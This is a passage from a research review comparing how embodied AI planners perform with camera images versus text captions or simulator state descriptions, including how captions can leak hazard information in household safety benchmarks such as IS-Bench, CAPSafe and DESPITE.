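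The gap between the first- and fourth-place models also shrank, from 23.6 points with images to 4.5 with captions. One reason may be that all the planners used descriptions from the same captioner, so differences in their own visual ability no longer affected the scores. Another may be that low scores leave less room for differences. A designer who compared these models only by their caption scores would underestimate how much they differ with images.

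GPT-6 Astra wrote the captions and also ranked first among the planners that read them. A model may find its own style of description easier to use. The table shows no obvious sign of this, since Astra kept about the same share of its image advantage as Gemini and InternVL, but an experiment with only one captioner can't rule it out.

Astra, which wrote the descriptions, was the most successful model when given images. The other planners still did worse with its descriptions than with the images themselves, so errors in Astra's perception are unlikely to explain most of the loss. A better explanation seems to be that Astra described each frame separately, without information about what mattered.

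The planners in these runs also avoided most of the difficulty that identical objects cause. In 46.9% of the tasks, at least one relevant category has several objects. In the mode that Wei and colleagues used for captions, the planner only names a category, and the executor picks the object by a rule that favours the one the task requires. Another mode requires the agent to find objects without searching by name and point to them in its images. This lowered Astra's success rate with images by 5.5 points overall and by 8.9 points on tasks with several objects in a relevant category. A text-only planner has no image to point at, so a benchmark with this requirement would need to give it another way to choose an object.

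### Which tasks suffered most

The supplement to SCOPER divides the tasks into four groups. Routine tasks state what to do. Observation-dependent tasks mostly require the agent to discover something, such as a running tap. Failure-recovery tasks include actions that go wrong, later disturbances, and extra problems that are present from the start. Composite tasks join two or three tasks from the other groups. GPT-6 Astra's success rates were as follows:

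| Task group | BEHAVIOR: images | BEHAVIOR: captions | BEHAVIOR: black | ProcTHOR: images | ProcTHOR: captions | ProcTHOR: black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 42.0% | 15.7% | 4.3% | 37.7% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Observation-dependent | 35.9% | 15.9% | 4.8% | 40.7% | 15.2% | 8.5% |
| Failure recovery | 73.8% | 19.5% | 6.2% | 39.7% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Composite | 35.3% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 4.7% | 3.7% |

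With captions, Astra kept the smallest share of its image score on composite tasks, about a fifth in both simulators, and the next smallest on failure recovery. The observation-dependent tasks suffered less, although they were designed around details that the instruction doesn't reveal. Gemini-3.8-flash also kept only 18% on composite tasks in each simulator. In ProcTHOR, it scored slightly higher on them with black images (3.3%) than with captions (2.7%), though a difference that small on 100 tasks is probably noise.

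Both results fit the kinds of loss described above. A composite task has more points at which an omission can cause a failure. Many failure-recovery tasks depend on comparing frames, for example to notice that a mug is still on the counter after the robot tried to lift it.

Wei and colleagues also measured what share of the reference solution's actions each agent carried out. Astra carried out 70.5% of them with images and about 59% with captions, but its success rate fell by two-thirds. With captions, it met about half of the goal conditions on average but rarely all of them. The captions seem to have been good enough for choosing most of the right actions, but not for completing the task.

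### Adding true states to the images

SCOPER's "oracle perception" setting, which added the true states and relations of visible objects to the images, raised success rates by only 2.1 to 3.6 points. Astra's success rate rose by 2.1 points in this setting but fell by 28 when captions replaced the images.

The two results are compatible because a fact helps a model much more when the model can't already see it. The small gain shows that missing object states were not the main obstacle for models that received images.

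Telling the models after each action whether it had achieved its intended effect helped much more, raising success rates by 6.8 to 12.4 points. Wei and colleagues caution against ranking the models' abilities by these gains, because the two kinds of help differ in how much they reveal and how directly they bear on the task. Even so, models evidently struggle to judge an action's outcome from images. Judging it from two separately written captions is probably harder still, which may explain much of the drop in the caption condition. Adding the same outcome messages to the caption runs would test that explanation.

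## What descriptions add: task hints and named hazards

GPT-6 Astra generated SCOPER's captions without the instruction as input, and planners that relied on them lost most of the benefit of the images. A captioner can also make the opposite mistake and do part of the planner's reasoning, as in the earlier example of the sink about to overflow. It can pick out the one object that matters, name a condition that the image only shows, or state what that condition will lead to.

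### Perception, inference and selection

Suppose the instruction is to boil pasta, and the camera shows a tea towel lying against a glowing burner. These invented captions all describe this frame.

| Caption | What the planner still has to work out |
|---|---|
| "A blue cloth touches an orange ring on a white surface." | That the ring is a hot burner, that the cloth could burn, and what to do |
| "A tea towel lies against a burner that is switched on." | That the towel could burn, and what to do |
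| "A tea towel on the stove is about to catch fire." | What to do |
| "Move the tea towel away from the burner before cooking." | Nothing |

Most people would accept the second caption as perception and reject the last one as a plan, but it is harder to say where between them a description starts to reveal the answer. Reading an orange glow as heat is already an inference, though one a native VLM also has to make. Words like "dirty" and "broken" describe an object's condition but also suggest what to do about it.

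A captioner that writes "about to catch fire" adds no information about the scene that the image lacked, but it does reasoning that the benchmark may be meant to measure in the planner. How much a caption should say therefore depends on the purpose of the test. Naming every hazard doesn't spoil a test of how well a model orders its steps, but in a test of whether the model notices hazards, "about to catch fire" gives away the answer.

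One benchmark draws the line formally. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, introduce DESPITE, a set of 12,279 planning tasks in text. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife. The planner receives the objects, the available actions and facts such as "child_near(table)", but not the rules that make an action dangerous. A hidden counter d applies those rules. It starts at zero, and after the i-th action aᵢ,

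dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ if aᵢ's danger condition holds in state sᵢ₋₁, and dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ otherwise,

where δ is the amount of danger that the action adds. A plan of n actions is safe if it reaches the goal and dₙ = 0. Putting the knife on the table raises the counter while the child is near, but putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer does not. The text supplies the state, and the planner has to infer the danger.

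The choice of which facts to include can still help the planner. A real kitchen contains thousands of facts, and a description that mentions the child but not the colour of the curtains has already narrowed the search for hazards. Zhang and colleagues found indirect evidence that this helps. They added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks, without changing the hazards. Averaged over seven models, the share of tasks completed safely fell by 18.6 percentage points. GPT-5-mini still produced workable plans for nearly all the tasks, but its safety score fell by 22.9 points. The experiment varied the list of actions rather than the description of the scene, so irrelevant facts might have a different effect. But it suggests that a short, relevant description makes a planner look more careful than it would be in a cluttered room.

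### Captions that target the right details

A captioner can select details better if it is told what the reader will need. *MemEye* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a benchmark of long conversations that contain images. The model answers questions about what the images showed, sometimes many sessions earlier. The benchmark tests memory, not planning, because the model takes no actions. But the text-based systems store a caption in place of each image, so they have the same handicap as a text-only planner.

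GPT-5.2 wrote the original captions when prompted for a detailed description. For a follow-up test on 120 questions, Guo and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4-mini to write new captions that specifically included written text, exact colours, the identity of individual objects, spatial relations and other fine attributes. The new captions were typically two to three times as long.

The 40 coarse questions depend on a scene or a region of it, and the 80 fine questions depend on a particular object or small visual detail. GPT-5.4-mini answered the questions, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 1. One memory system retrieved the ten parts of the conversation that best matched the question, while the other passed on the whole history, up to a length limit.

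| System and type of question | Original images | Generic captions | Task-aware captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, coarse | 0.590 | 0.425 | 0.595 |
| Retrieval, fine | 0.428 | 0.235 | 0.387 |
| Whole history, coarse | 0.449 | 0.528 | 0.636 |
| Whole history, fine | 0.432 | 0.298 | 0.418 |

With retrieval, the new captions matched the images on coarse questions and closed most of the gap on fine ones. On the finest questions, which depend on details such as small print or an exact colour, the images still scored about 0.1 higher in both systems. A benchmark that used only the generic captions would have greatly overstated how much of the loss came from the text format.

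It is unclear how much of the gain came from the prompt, because the captioner changed at the same time. Guo and colleagues describe GPT-5.4-mini as the stronger captioner, and like Astra in SCOPER, it also read its own captions, which may have helped. The first prompt, though labelled "generic", already asked for colours, textures, positions and anything else that might help with future questions. The second prompt didn't include the questions, but its list closely matches the benchmark's question categories, so it in effect told the captioner what kinds of questions to expect.

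Such a list can also backfire. It often did in *CaptionQA*, where it apparently led captioners to write less, whereas GPT-5.4-mini wrote more. A designer who adds such a list to the prompt should check the resulting captions.

### Captions written with the question in view

*BLUEX Revisited* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison because only the captioner's input changed. The benchmark has 1,422 multiple-choice questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, 610 of them with images. GPT-4o captioned every image twice, once from the image alone and once when also given the question and answer options. Eighteen language models then answered the questions using each set of captions.

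Showing GPT-4o the question when it wrote captions made almost no difference to accuracy. On the questions with images, the 18 models gained half a percentage point on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 3.0. DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.9% with question-aware captions, 74.1% with captions written without the question, and 66.8% with no captions. But the question-aware captions were only about half as long, because GPT-4o used the question to leave out details that were mostly not needed.

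All eight models with 10 billion parameters or fewer did slightly better with the shorter captions, while most of the larger ones did slightly worse or the same. The differences are too small to prove much, but they would make sense if weaker models had more trouble finding the relevant detail in a long description.

An exam question usually comes with one or two images, so even long captions are manageable. An embodied agent may accumulate dozens of captions in an episode, so leaving out irrelevant details could help its planner considerably more. The question in an exam is also explicit, whereas in a household task the captioner may have to guess which details the instruction will involve. If it guesses wrong, the planner won't receive the details it needs.

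Showing the captioner the task can also make its descriptions less accurate. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system in which a captioner describes a screenshot and a language model uses the description to judge whether a software agent has completed a task on a website or phone. They withheld the user's instruction from the captioner because showing it made hallucinations worse. The captioner would describe page elements that were relevant to the task but weren't on the screen.

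In a kitchen, a captioner given the task "put a clean mug on the desk" would make the same error if it described a clean mug on the counter when the only mug there was dirty, or when there was none. The false detail would be the one the planner needs for the task. After the last step, the captioner might also falsely report that the mug is on the desk, and the planner would stop.

The captions still worked well without the instruction. On tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the captioner combined with GPT-4 agreed with the benchmark's checks 82.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for GPT-4V, which looked at the screenshots directly. On 120 Android tasks, the captioner combined with Mixtral, an open language model, agreed with human judges 92.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% for GPT-4V. But screens suit captions unusually well because much of what matters on them is already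 text, and Pan and colleagues gave their captioner the output of a text-recognition program.

Their captioner was also a small open model from 2023, which they had trained further on 1,263 screenshots with descriptions. The instruction may bias a current captioner's descriptions less. GPT-4o evidently handled the exam questions well, since its captions got shorter without lowering the scores. In EXPRESS-Bench, an agent explores a building to answer a question. The captioner was given that question, unlike SCOPER's captioner.

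### Named hazards and IS-Bench

Safety tests are especially sensitive to the wording of a description. In an ordinary task, the instruction states the goal, so a caption that mentions the goal object reveals little. In a safety test, the instruction usually leaves out the hazard because the test is whether the agent notices it, so a caption that names the hazard can give away the answer.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to put an apple on a plate and opens the cabinet to find the plate stained. A planner whose caption omits the stains will serve food on a dirty plate and look careless. If the caption reads "a plate covered with stains", the planner only has to apply the rule that food belongs on clean plates. The paper uses this phrase to explain how text-only benchmarks can leak safety information.

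The benchmark has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks, in a physics simulator. The agent receives images from five cameras, a list of objects it can handle and a record of its past actions. The benchmark ties each risk to an action rather than checking only the final state. For example, a plate must be clean before the agent puts an apple on it, and wiping it afterwards doesn't count. About a quarter of the risks require a precaution like this, and the rest require a step after the action, such as turning off a stove.

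To find out what helps, Lu and colleagues kept the images and added one of three things: boxes around the visible objects the agent can handle, a caption written by the model itself, or a true description of how the objects were arranged at the start. One measure was safety awareness, the share of risks a model names when asked about possible dangers before planning.

Boxes helped most clearly with safety awareness, which rose from 47.8% to 65.7% for Gemini-2.5-pro and by an average of 13.5 percentage points across models. A box shows where an object is, but not that it is dirty or too close to a flame, so the models still had to infer the danger. The boxes therefore seem to be legitimate help with perception, although they also draw attention to the objects the agent can use. The benchmark's main results table also gives 65.7% for Gemini-2.5-pro, so those runs probably included the boxes.

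Captions didn't help, and most models, including GPT-4o, named fewer risks with them. Lu and colleagues suggest that the captions were too general to convey the precise relations between objects that make a situation dangerous. That seems plausible, but a simpler reason to expect little benefit is that each model wrote its captions from images it already had, so they couldn't add anything new about the scene. A caption that left out a hazard could still draw the model's attention away from it. The result doesn't show how well a text-only planner would do with the same captions, because every model also had the images.

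The true descriptions significantly raised both the share of tasks that models completed safely and the share of precautions they took. Lu and colleagues suspect that the text leaked hints, so the models didn't have to recognise the risks themselves. The improvement was smaller for risks that need action afterwards, probably because a model can often handle those using the record of its own actions. For example, if the record shows that the model turned on the stove, it can infer without a picture that it should turn the stove off.

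The suspicion is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it, because a true description would also raise the score if it only corrected mistakes in perception, such as missing an oil bottle on the stove. To separate the two explanations, one could compare a description that only gives positions with one that also includes words like "stained", or check whether the text makes models take the same precautions when nothing is wrong.

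IS-Bench shows how much a model can gain when the text fully reveals the hazards. It compared three prompts: one with only an instruction to consider possible hazards, one with an instruction to list the risks before planning, and one with the exact safety conditions the agent had to meet.

| Safety text in the prompt | GPT-4o: precautions taken | GPT-4o: safe success | Gemini-2.5-pro: precautions taken | Gemini-2.5-pro: safe success |
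|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 16.7% | 33.8% | 30.3% | 42.5% |
| Instruction to list the risks first | 44.8% | 33.8% | 62.9% | 52.5% |
| The exact safety conditions | 94.1% | 67.5% | 100.0% | 58.8% |

"Safe success" is the share of tasks that the agent completes while meeting every applicable safety condition. With the same images and skills, GPT-4o took about one in six precautions when given a general reminder and nearly all of them when the prompt spelled them out. A caption like "the plate is too dirty for food" would give the agent some of the same help as the explicit prompt, but readers couldn't tell this from the results table.

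### Giving the hazards in text on purpose

Some designers put the hazards into the text deliberately. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) does this to test reasoning about safety separately from perception. Its planner receives a structured list of objects with properties such as material, temperature and cleanliness. The entry for a plate, for example, may record that it is dirty or made of metal. By the standard of IS-Bench this text leaks hazard information, but *CAPSafe* is meant to test only whether the planner can work out what those properties imply.

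In the first part of the benchmark, a model judges whether a single action is safe in a given environment. Half of the 1,000 cases are unsafe. In the second part, the model writes a complete plan for each of 243 long household tasks. The environments contain an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. About five of these hazards can arise during the task and seven afterwards, such as a fridge left open. A program then runs the plan in a text-based simulator and checks for hazards before each action and at the end.

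| Model | Single actions judged correctly | Safe success, basic prompt | Safe success, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 88.2% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.6% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

Qwen3-32B was the best of the nine models at judging single actions, but it completed fewer than a third of the long tasks safely. Part of the difference is ordinary planning failure, since it reached the goal, safely or not, in only 49% to 58% of tasks. Gemini-3-pro reached the goal in over 90% of tasks with every prompt, so most of its failures with the basic prompt were safety failures. Yet it judged 99.2% of the unsafe actions correctly when asked about them one at a time, so it could evidently recognize the hazards but often didn't account for them when writing a plan.

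The best score, 78.2%, also depended on much extra help. The basic prompt includes two example plans from hazard-free environments. For the best score, Gemini-3-pro instead received example plans that avoid hazards and general guidelines summarising the hazards in the dataset, and it had to review its own plan before submitting it. The prompt therefore gave hints about what to look for, and the environment description listed every hazard as a written property.

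For a robot with cameras, the failures are the most useful part of the result. Gemini-3-pro failed on more than a fifth of the tasks, and because it didn't have to interpret images, better cameras or captions alone would not have fixed those plans. The 78.2% success rate is a much weaker guide to how often a real robot would succeed, because the robot would first have to discover that the plate is dirty or that a spoon is inside the closed microwave. Some of the listed properties, such as whether a potato has expired, may not be visible. Farag and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as a certificate that a system is ready to use.

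DESPITE supports the first conclusion. On a harder subset of 1,044 tasks, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview produced a workable plan for all but 0.4%, yet more than a quarter of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 did best, but nearly one in five of its workable plans still triggered a danger. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of tasks a model completes safely, S, is close to a simple product:

S ≈ F × SI.

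Here F is the share of tasks with a workable plan, and SI is the share whose plan avoids the danger, whether or not every step would work. The fit across 23 models was very close (R² = 0.99).

A pipeline that converts observations to text would need at least one more factor, the probability q that the text includes the fact the danger depends on. With GPT-5's values, F = 0.995 and SI = 0.814, the product without q is 0.81. If the converter mentioned the crucial fact only 80% of the time, the product would fall to about 0.65. This rough estimate assumes that the planner never avoids an unmentioned danger by luck and that the converter's omissions are unrelated to task difficulty.

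Zhang and colleagues argue that failure rates on their text can serve as a lower bound on those of deployed systems, because a model that plans dangerously from complete and unambiguous facts is unlikely to do better with richer input. That is probably right in most cases, but an image can contain a warning that the text lacks, and a robot that looks again after each action can correct itself.

### The same hazards as images and as text

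Few studies have presented the same hazards as both text and images, and their results disagree. For *EARBench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to invent risky scenes and describe each in text, and the image generator Midjourney to make matching pictures. The dataset has 1,318 text cases and 1,318 image cases. Vision-language models wrote plans for both, and another language model judged whether each plan involved the risk the scene was built around.

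The risk rate was only marginally lower with images. The text didn't help, even though it came from a specification built around the hazard. With the models of the time, there was little room for a difference, since between about 93% and 98% of plans were risky across all those tested. Zhu and colleagues show that an accurate description doesn't automatically make a planner safe, but their results are little guide to how text and images would compare for a model that often avoids hazards.

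Results on MSSBench suggest the opposite. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) paired the same instruction with a safe and an unsafe image. For example, an instruction to heat food is unsafe when a knife is inside the microwave. In the 760 household cases, the eight models responded correctly to at least 97.9% of the safe images but to only 0.5% to 13.4% of the unsafe ones. They simply followed the instruction. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) reports that performance on MSSBench improves when the models receive correct captions, which suggests that visual understanding is a bottleneck.

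However, a correct caption of an unsafe scene is likely to mention the knife, so it may help with judging safety as well as with perception. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) separates the two steps by asking three models both what an image shows and whether the situation is safe. The models answered the question about the image correctly for 48 to 51 of 60 image pairs, but gave the right safety verdict for only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image to be safe, it had correctly identified what was in the image, so most of these failures came after perception. A caption that names the knife and also calls it a danger would supply the judgment missing in those cases.

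Captions written by models reveal less about hazards. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tests everyday risks that often depend on small visual details. Replacing the images with captions did not improve safety for two of the three models and improved it by about 4.75% for the third, although two earlier studies had found models to be safer with captions. The paper's explanation is that the captions often missed the dangerous detail. This fits the other results. Text seems to make a model safer mainly when it mentions the hazard, which depends on who or what wrote the text.

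The instruction can also leak the answer. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examines 150 household pairs from MSSBench in which the safe and unsafe cases have identical instructions, so only the image distinguishes them. All the models ranked these cases at close to chance. In pairs whose instructions differed, ten of fourteen models ranked the cases better from the text alone than with the image included. On such pairs, a pipeline that converts images to text could score well whatever its captions contained.

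A planner can also get a good safety score by treating everything as dangerous. In *HazardArena* (2026), a vision-language model acts as a safety judge for a robot, and each unsafe situation has a safe counterpart. With text alone, the judge flagged most of the unsafe cases, but the smaller of two models also flagged 30% of the safe ones, and the larger flagged 25%. Adding the image lowered these false-alarm rates to 15% and 14%. A test with only unsafe cases would have missed this improvement and made the text-only judge look almost as good as the one given images.

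## Text taken from the simulator's own state

CAPSafe's planner got its object lists from facts the environment already stored, so it didn't depend on a captioner. Many text versions of household benchmarks similarly use a program to turn the simulator's stored facts into sentences.

### How the program writes a description

The best-known example is ALFWorld. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, took several thousand household tasks from the visual ALFRED dataset and built a matching text game for each one. The game stores the scene as a list of PDDL facts. If the player is standing at a closed microwave with a mug inside, the list is

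at(player, microwave), in(mug, microwave), closed(microwave), openable(microwave).

When the player opens the microwave, the game changes the microwave's state from "closed" to "open". A text generator then chooses a template that fits the action and fills in the names to produce "You open the microwave 1. In it, you see a mug 1." If an action fails or changes nothing, the text is "Nothing happens", with no explanation.

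The mug's location is in the list from the start, but the text doesn't include it until the microwave is open, so the agent still has to search. LoTa-WAH, a text benchmark built on the VirtualHome simulator, instead names every category of object in the home at the start. After that, it reports only whether each action worked (Xu, Zheng and Mu, *RoboAgent*, 2026).

### What the text adds and leaves out

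Even ALFWorld's fairly restrained text contains facts that no single camera frame could show. Each game opens with a list of all the furniture the agent can walk to, including any behind the agent. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives a typical opening: "Looking quickly around you, you see a armchair 1, a coffeetable 1", and so on.

Numbered object names also help distinguish objects of the same type. If "tomato 1" appears in one observation and "tomato 2" in a later one, the planner can infer that there are two tomatoes, which captions often leave unclear. The "examine" command can also reveal that an object is clean, or that it is hot or cold, which a photograph rarely shows.

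The templates leave out colour, shape, size and distance. The planner reads that a mug is on a table, but not that it is at the far edge behind a vase. Some of these omissions change which actions are possible, such as fitting a large pot into a microwave in the text game.

### Perfect perception is still a converter

Even without recognition errors, S(state, p) isn't the planner's own score, because a designer still chose which facts the text includes.

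The gap between state text and images also has more than one cause. Let V be a true description of only what the camera can see. Then

S(state, p) − S(images, p) = [S(state, p) − S(V, p)] + [S(V, p) − S(images, p)].

The first bracket is the benefit of facts from outside the camera's view. The second is the effect of replacing an image with true sentences about the same view, which removes recognition errors but also any details the sentences omit. An experiment that compares only state text with images measures the sum of the two, so it can't show how much comes from perception.

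### From ALFWorld's text games to the visual simulator

Shridhar and colleagues' agent, BUTLER, plans with a small language model trained in the text games to imitate a rule-based expert. In the visual simulator, an object detector finds the objects in each frame, and a program puts their names into the same templates as the text games. A controller then turns commands such as "go to" into movements. In the visual simulator, BUTLER is therefore a text-converted pipeline whose converter produces text in the format of a state description.

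They also tested a version with true object detections and a controller that teleports the agent to its destination. These are the success rates of the agent trained on all six task types. "Familiar" rooms appeared in training, but with the objects arranged differently.

| Where the planner ran | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| Visual simulator, true detections and teleporting | 37% | 26% |
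| Visual simulator, detector and ordinary navigation | 19% | 10% |

In familiar rooms, the planner lost 21 points when it moved from text to images, but only 3 when it was given true detections and teleporting. In new rooms, it lost 25 points without that help and 9 with it. Physical limits missing from the text game, such as the size of the pot, probably explain much of the loss that remains with help. The rest of the drop comes from detection and navigation, whose effects can't be separated because the test changed both at once. The scores in the top row are also slightly inflated, because Shridhar and colleagues trained each agent eight times and kept the version that did best on text.

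The text games were still useful for training. They ran about seven times as fast as the visual simulator. Shridhar and colleagues trained agents in each environment for the same number of episodes, then tested them in the visual simulator with true detections and teleporting. In new rooms, the agent trained on text succeeded on 34.3% of tasks, compared with 23.1% for the one trained in the visual simulator. In familiar rooms, the agent trained on text succeeded on 27.1%, and the one trained in the visual simulator on 33.6%.

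BUTLER also did better than two agents that received numerical image features instead of sentences. It succeeded on 18.8% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 10.0% and 11.4% for the other two. Those agents were much simpler than current native VLMs, so the result doesn't establish how the two approaches compare today.

The planner also depended on familiar wording. When goals in people's own words replaced the templated ones, BUTLER's success rate fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3% in new ones. A text version of a task can simplify the language as well as the perception.

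### RoboAgent's comparison

Xu and colleagues ran RoboAgent, a much newer agent, in both versions of ALFWorld. It uses one small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to decide what to do next, suggest where to search, find objects in the image, describe them, choose actions and summarise the results. They trained it on images and tested it on text without further training.

Their results tables also include scores that earlier papers reported for other agents. SEEA-R1, a trained agent, used a vision-language model for images and a related language model for text.

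| Agent | Images | Text, familiar rooms | Text, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 24.0% | 78.6% | 83.6% |
| SEEA-R1 | 36.0% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| RoboAgent | 77.6% | 92.1% | 94.0% |

RoboAgent's breakdown by task type shows that its image score comes from the 134 tasks in new rooms. It solved 104 of them with images and 126 with text, a gap of 16 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap was around 55 to 60 points, though its two scores may come from less closely matched tests.

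With images, the model has to recognise the target object and describe its state. In the text version, a program instead checks whether the object's name appears in the latest observation and copies any properties listed there. Xu and colleagues conclude that the text version is easier and that visual recognition still limits planning performance.

That seems right, and the furniture list can't explain the gap, because RoboAgent received a list of places to search in both versions. But the feedback differed. With images, the agent learned only whether each action was possible, while the text version described the outcome. Some of the 16 points may come from this extra information.

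Xu and colleagues also note that some earlier tests of ALFWorld's "visual" version gave agents text feedback after each action, sometimes including a list of newly visible objects. Scores from these tests partly measure performance on text, so they may understate how much harder the tasks are with images than with text.

### Adding images to text that is already complete

In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Cloud vs. Local Multimodal Models for Embodied Task Planning*, Benke (2026) tested nine models in ALFWorld. Seven were open models that ran on a desktop computer, and two ran on outside servers. Each model attempted six tasks ten times each in every mode it supported, for 1,020 episodes in total.

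The "visual" mode gave models an image along with the usual ALFWorld text. The thesis therefore measures what an image adds to a state description, and can't show how well the models would do with images alone.

| Models | Text | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Seven local models | 340 of 420 (81.0%) | 318 of 420 (75.7%) |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 51 of 60 (85.0%) | 51 of 60 (85.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56 of 60 (93.3%) | Takes no images |
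| All | 447 of 540 (82.8%) | 369 of 480 (76.9%) |

The totals slightly overstate the difference because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a strong text-only planner, counts only towards the text score. The eight models that ran in both modes succeeded in 391 episodes with text alone and 369 with the added image.

Almost all of that difference comes from one task. These models succeeded in 48 of 80 attempts to examine a bowl with a desk lamp when they had only text, but in 27 of 80 with the image. On the other five tasks combined, they succeeded 343 times with text and 342 times with the image. Gemma-4-12B often failed to stop generating text but happened to do so less often with images, which offset some small losses among the other models in those totals.

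The lamp task is a poor test of perception. The instruction is to look at the bowl, but in the simulator the agent succeeds only if it holds the bowl where the lamp is and switches the lamp on. A model can therefore examine the bowl under the lamp, as the instruction seems to require, and still fail. It is unclear why images made this worse.

Slower responses also contributed to the failures with images, because images increased the typical time per action for every model and an episode failed if one response took more than two minutes. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in all 60 text episodes and in 52 with images. Four of its eight failures were timeouts, which might not have happened on a faster computer.

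Benke suggests that the text was more reliable, since it named every relevant object while the camera sometimes barely showed the target. This fits the results and explains why an image could add time without helping. The thesis recommends that robots use a separate perception system to supply a planner with structured text. That design may work well, but these runs didn't test it, because the text came from the simulator and a real perception system would make mistakes.

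### The Lockbox experiment

In all these comparisons, true text was at least as useful as images. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) reports a case in which it seemed less useful. The task was a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. Some parts block others, and the agent has to discover how by trying to move them. OpenAI's o1 chose which part to move, and a robot arm tried to move it. The agent succeeded if it moved the target part within 20 steps.

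Zenkri and Brock gave o1 ten attempts at the puzzle with each of three kinds of observation: colour images, colour images with depth, and the true position of each part in text. o1 eventually solved it in 80% of attempts with each kind, but reaching that rate took 11 steps with plain colour images and 15 with the text positions. Images with depth mostly fell in between. A simple strategy modelled on how people solve such puzzles always succeeded, and it reached 80% after 9 steps.

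The model misjudged the result of an action 21.7% of the time with colour images and 26.8% of the time when depth was added. With text taken from the simulator's state, it still made this mistake 4.9% of the time, although the answer was in its input. Zenkri and Brock suspected that the visual mistakes helped by making the model try something different.

One study used GPT-4o as the planner for a simulated lockbox with text observations. The experimenters reversed the reported outcome of each action with a set probability, without changing the lockbox itself. They ran 30 attempts at each error level. GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of attempts when every report was correct. Its success rate peaked at about 66% when 40% of the reports were wrong, then fell at higher error levels.

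The proposed explanation is that accurate feedback let the model get stuck. If a part doesn't move, the next description is identical to the last, so nothing prompts the model to change its approach, and it may repeat a sequence of moves until it runs out of steps. False reports can break this pattern. In the simulation, repeated sequences were least common at the 40% error level, and success was lower where repetition was more common (r = −0.69).

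The amount of noise at the peak is striking. If a report about a yes-or-no outcome is wrong with probability f, it carries at most

1 − H(f) bits, where H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f).

For f = 0.4, this is about 0.03 bits, compared with 1 bit for a report that is always right. GPT-4o therefore did best when each report was almost useless as evidence. The improvement probably came from wider exploration, and Zenkri and Brock warn against treating it as better reasoning.

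The evidence that noise helped in the physical experiment is weaker. Ten attempts per condition are too few to give a four-step difference much weight. If visual mistakes fully explained the result, one might expect images with depth to work best, since they led to the most mistakes, but plain images did better. The simulation used a different model, and both models are now old. Still, the experiment shows that S(state, p) isn't necessarily an upper limit on S(images, p), because visual mistakes may help a planner by interrupting a bad pattern of actions.

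### Captions as a training aid in Gym-V

Text about the state can also affect how a model learns. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning and compared training on images alone with training on images and captions. They used four environments: finding the largest island in a grid, finding the longest path through a graph, Minesweeper, and FrozenLake.

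Captions improved learning in all four tasks. They helped most in the longest-path task, where the model made little progress with images alone but quickly reached a nearly perfect score with captions. The image in this task shows a network of points and weighted connections, so the model doesn't have to read the image if the caption lists them.

Meng and colleagues call their captions "natural-language state descriptions" and give "state summaries" as an example of the text their system can add to an observation. This wording suggests that a program wrote the captions from the environment's true state, though it doesn't rule out a captioning model. If a program did write them, the experiment provides little evidence about the captions that a text-only planner would get from a camera.

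The training method may also have favoured captions. Meng and colleagues froze the image encoder, so the image-only model couldn't learn to encode images better. The model given captions was also trained with them, and it might do poorly without them.

### Should benchmarks test planning without perception?

LangSuitE, a benchmark that Jia, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, presents six kinds of embodied task entirely in text. A single text interface can cover many environments without a separate simulator for each. The benchmark is also meant to test whether a language model can build up knowledge of a world from successive observations. Cheng, Tu and colleagues, who created EmbodiedEval, object that text benchmarks downplay visual grounding (connecting words to what is in the image) and spatial reasoning.

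The results support the practical argument. ALFWorld's text games ran much faster than its visual simulator, and what an agent learned in them partly carried over to it. RoboAgent showed that planning skills can also transfer from visual environments to text. Text can also expose failures unrelated to vision, such as GPT-4o's repeated moves in the simulated lockbox.

But the objection about visual grounding is also well supported. GPT-4o solved about four-fifths of ALFWorld's tasks from text and fewer than a quarter from images, so its text score would be a very poor estimate of its performance with a camera. Text scores can also understate the differences between agents. In new rooms, GPT-4o and SEEA-R1 were 1.5 points apart on text and 12 points apart on images. The three agents in the table ranked in the same order with text and with images.

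Visual grounding matters more in some benchmarks than in others, however. SCOPER's models gained little when they received true object states along with the images.

The objection about spatial reasoning is harder to test with ALFWorld. Its text leaves out most spatial detail, but its visual version doesn't require much spatial reasoning from the planner either, because in both versions the planner names a piece of furniture and the system finds the route. Giving the planner images would not test navigation unless the planner also had to choose the route.

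## Tasks that can be solved without images

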